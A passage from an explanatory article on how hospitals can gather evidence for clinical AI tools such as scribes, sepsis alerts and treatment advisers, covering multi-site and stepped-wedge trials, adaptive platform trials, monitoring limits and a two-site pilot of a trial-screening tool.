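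Differences between hospitals are a good reason to distrust a single trial, but they don't justify deploying without one. If a trial in Boston is weak evidence about a hospital in rural Kansas, a supplier's accuracy figures are even weaker evidence. Only a trial with several sites can show how much the effect varies, as the kidney-alert trial did by including both teaching and non-teaching hospitals.

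Researchers can use transportability analysis to partly adjust a trial's result for a new hospital. Suppose a sepsis alert prevents 2 deaths per 100 septic patients over 75 and 0.5 per 100 younger ones. If 20% of the trial's patients were over 75, the alert prevented 0.8 deaths per 100 patients overall. At a hospital where half of the septic patients are over 75, the expected figure is 1.25. Fosset and colleagues warn that this method fails when nobody measured the features that affect the result. If the alert worked because the trial hospital had plenty of nurses, and the researchers didn't record staffing, the adjusted figure will be wrong.

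Local conditions matter most for tools whose output staff must act on. Responding to a sepsis alert may require a free bed, and a treatment adviser may recommend a test the clinic can't do. An AI scribe depends less on local conditions, although patients' languages and accents could affect it.

#### The clinician's final say

Vyonne Njeri, the Kenyan clinical officer, told NPR that AI Consult's recommendations help about half the time and are seldom wrong, according to Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026). A mediocre tool does little harm beyond taking up clinicians' time if they can recognise and ignore its unhelpful recommendations, but trials with planted errors show that even trained doctors accept much of the bad advice they see.

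The clinician's final say also can't protect a patient when staff have come to rely on a sepsis alert and it fails to appear, because there is no warning to overrule. Clinician review is a better safeguard for scribes, because the doctor heard the conversation and can correct the note, though a missing sentence is easy to overlook. For a treatment adviser, the safeguard depends on whether the clinician knows enough to judge the advice, and the clinicians with the most to gain from it may be the least able to judge it.

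#### The cost of waiting

According to the Kenyan researchers, 60% of people who die from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries had already reached the health system. Better decisions in clinics could save many such patients. Njeri's team sometimes sees five or six patients an hour, often with no specialist to consult. Bilal Mateen of PATH, which sponsored the trial, is working to introduce the tool in other countries despite the inconclusive result.

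If the trial's best estimate of five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients is right, a year without the tool would mean about 2,000 avoidable failures across Penda's 400,000 annual visits. But at the two ends of the trial's confidence interval, the delay would cause 5,200 failures or prevent 400. Many of these failures would be return visits for minor illnesses.

Waiting deprives patients of a benefit only if the tool works, which a trial is meant to find out. Mateen can point to a favourable estimate because PATH ran a trial. That trial delayed the tool less than the publication dates suggest. Enrolment took 12 weeks, during which about half of the clinicians had the tool, and the results appeared almost 11 months after the last follow-up. Releasing results sooner would remove most of the delay without giving up the control group.

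Waiting for a trial does the most harm where clinicians are scarce and the tool is cheap, as in Kenya. Delaying an AI scribe in a rich country mainly means a few more months of paperwork. A sepsis alert deployed without a trial might save lives in those months, or it might take up time that nurses could have used to save lives.

#### What monitoring can catch

Fosset and colleagues separate monitoring into two activities. Performance monitoring tracks the model, including its accuracy, the number of alerts and whether staff use it as intended. Clinical impact monitoring tracks patient outcomes, such as deaths and length of stay. Maw and colleagues point out that much of this data is already in the record system, so a hospital could follow it almost in real time.

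Monitoring is good at finding technical faults, such as images in the wrong format or alerts that don't display. But Fosset and colleagues stress that neither activity shows whether the tool caused a change in patients' health. The radiotherapy example shows that a model can do harm even as its accuracy improves, so monitoring performance alone could be worse than not monitoring at all.

Small numbers make it harder to spot harm in patients' outcomes. In the invented hospital described earlier, 200 patients develop sepsis each year and 50 of them die. Chance alone would make the number of deaths vary between about 38 and 62 in most years. If an alert caused five extra deaths a year, nobody would notice, though the extra deaths would add up to 50 over ten years.

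### Applying the arguments to three tools

*Nature Medicine* has argued in an editorial that the evidence for a tool should be in proportion to what its makers say it does, as Developments Today's *Medical AI is spreading faster than the evidence behind it* reports. A company that promises only smoother workflow would need less evidence than one that promises better health. The possible harm should matter as well, or a company could avoid a trial by promising very little. On that basis, a hospital might reasonably ask for the following before wide use:

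| Tool | Main difficulty | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Scribe | Suppliers change it often | A short randomised trial of time saved, with a check of notes against recordings, repeated after major updates |
| Sepsis alert | Its harm looks like ordinary illness | A randomised trial in several hospitals that counts all deaths |
| Treatment adviser in primary care | Serious outcomes are too rare for most trials | A randomised trial of clinicians' decisions, then a much larger randomised roll-out that counts deaths and admissions |

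### Silent running, then a randomised roll-out

A hospital that has already decided to buy a tool can still collect good evidence while introducing it. It first runs the tool silently on current patients. At Stanford, researchers did this with 12 models that each predicted a laboratory test result, and *DEPLOYR* reports that the models' accuracy differed from estimates based on past records. Joshi and colleagues suggest also using the silent run to measure an early outcome closely related to the one that matters. For a sepsis alert, this could be how often the score rises before doctors order antibiotics. There is no agreed standard for silent runs, so the hospital has to decide what counts as passing.

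If the tool passes, the hospital turns the roll-out into a stepped-wedge trial by randomising the order in which wards get the tool. Most hospitals can't train everybody at once, so some wards would wait anyway. Fosset and colleagues cite a stepped-wedge trial by Manz and colleagues that gave cancer doctors machine-learning predictions of which patients were likely to die, and prompts to act on them. The doctors had more conversations with high-risk patients about what the patients wanted from their care. The trial tested the predictions and prompts together, so it couldn't show how much the predictions contributed.

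A randomised roll-out can show that a tool changed an outcome while some wards had it and others didn't, but it can't measure effects that take longer to appear, such as a loss of skill, because every ward has the tool by the end. It protects patients only if managers decide beforehand what result would make them stop. Without such a rule, the hospital is only deploying the tool slowly, though it will still learn afterwards whether deploying it was a mistake.

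### Trials that admit new versions

For models that need regular updates, Fosset and colleagues recommend adaptive platform trials, which can add and drop versions as they go. The versions can share a control group, so the trial needs fewer patients. Under the Kenyan trial's assumptions, comparing one version with ordinary care takes about 7,700 patients, or 3,850 in each group. Three separate trials would need 23,100. A platform that tests all three versions at once would need 15,400, in three groups with the tool and one without. The reduction is smaller if the versions arrive one after another, because they then share fewer control patients.

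Rosenthal and colleagues go further with what they call dynamic deployment. They treat the model, its users, the screens and the training as one system, and let all of it change during use. Developers might retrain the model on data from new patients, rewrite its instructions or replace it with a competitor's model. Researchers judge the system by measures such as patient outcomes or the time doctors spend on notes. A hospital can use dynamic deployment with or without a control group.

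A trial that allows model updates is a good way to handle changing models, provided it has a control group. It measures the effect of a continually updated service, which is what a hospital with a subscription gets. But the average can hide a bad update. If a service prevents four deaths per 1,000 patients for nine months and then causes six per 1,000 for three months, it still prevents a net 1.5 per 1,000 over the year. Researchers therefore need to examine each period separately, which leaves fewer patients in each analysis.

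Without a control group, dynamic deployment is monitoring combined with frequent changes, and it can't show that patients are better off. Fosset and colleagues describe how a model that learns from its own results can also go wrong. If a sepsis alert leads doctors to treat high-risk patients early, more of them survive. When the model is retrained on those records, it may learn that such patients are safe and stop warning about them.

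Rosenthal and colleagues point to early-phase drug trials, which have used adaptive methods for more than 30 years. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because in those trials the assignment of patients to treatments changes but the drug stays the same. Rosenthal and colleagues accept that dynamic deployment doesn't suit every tool. Tools that read images have less to gain from it, and in surgical robots or systems that act without a human, the risks of continual learning might outweigh the benefits. Hospitals that rent a commercial language model may not be able to retrain it at all.

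### Letting monitoring trigger a trial

Fosset and colleagues propose that new or high-risk models go through a trial before deployment, while low-risk models that have proved accurate elsewhere and behave stably can go into use with monitoring alone. After deployment, the response depends on what monitoring finds:

| What the hospital finds | What it does |
|---|---|
| Risk scores drift slightly, within limits set in advance, with no sign of an effect on patients | Keeps monitoring |
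| Accuracy falls for some patients, who may be worse off | Pauses the tool for them, corrects it, then runs a randomised trial that measures both accuracy and patients' outcomes |
| The tool fails badly, or doctors adopt a new definition of the disease | Pauses the tool for everyone and runs a full trial of patients' outcomes before turning it back on |

An audit is enough if the question is only whether staff followed the monitoring plan. This scheme reserves expensive trials for tools that show signs of trouble, but a tool that has never helped anyone may show no such signs. A useful tool could also trigger a pause, because successful treatment can make the tool's predictions look less accurate.

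The limits are hard to set. If a hospital checks one measure every week and investigates whenever the figure is among the most extreme 5% expected by chance, it will have at least one false alarm in 93% of years. Wider limits reduce false alarms, but real problems then take longer to detect. The scheme also needs a team with a clinician, a data scientist, a statistician, a regulatory specialist and a patient representative, which many small hospitals don't have.

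The scheme covers only tools that predict a risk. Fosset and colleagues say that language models need more than this, so the question of how to handle scribes and treatment advisers remains open. A new sepsis alert would probably count as high-risk and need a trial before deployment, which is also what supporters of requiring trials want.

### Two sites before expansion

Indiana University Health is trying Triomics Prism at two of its cancer clinics before deciding whether to use it everywhere. The tool searches patients' records to find clinical trials they could join and doesn't advise on treatment. Regenstrief Institute's *Evaluating AI-Enabled Trial Screening in Real-World Oncology Workflows* (2026) describes one team studying whether staff use the tool and how much work it creates, and another checking how well it reads different kinds of records. The drug company Eli Lilly is funding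 the evaluation through a grant. Regenstrief had no results to report in February 2026 and didn't mention randomisation.

Two sites are enough to find out whether the tool fits into a clinic's work, whether staff trust it and whether it fails on some records. The chosen sites differed in staffing and record-keeping in the ways most likely to reveal such problems. But two sites can't show that the tool increases the number of patients who join trials, because any rise could come from a new nurse or a newly opened trial. Randomising wouldn't solve this, because each group would contain only one clinic.

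This seems a proportionate first step for a tool whose typical mistake is to miss a trial that staff might also have missed. It wouldn't provide enough evidence to expand the use of a sepsis alert. Indiana University Health's other clinics don't have the tool yet, so the health system could still randomise the order in which they get it.
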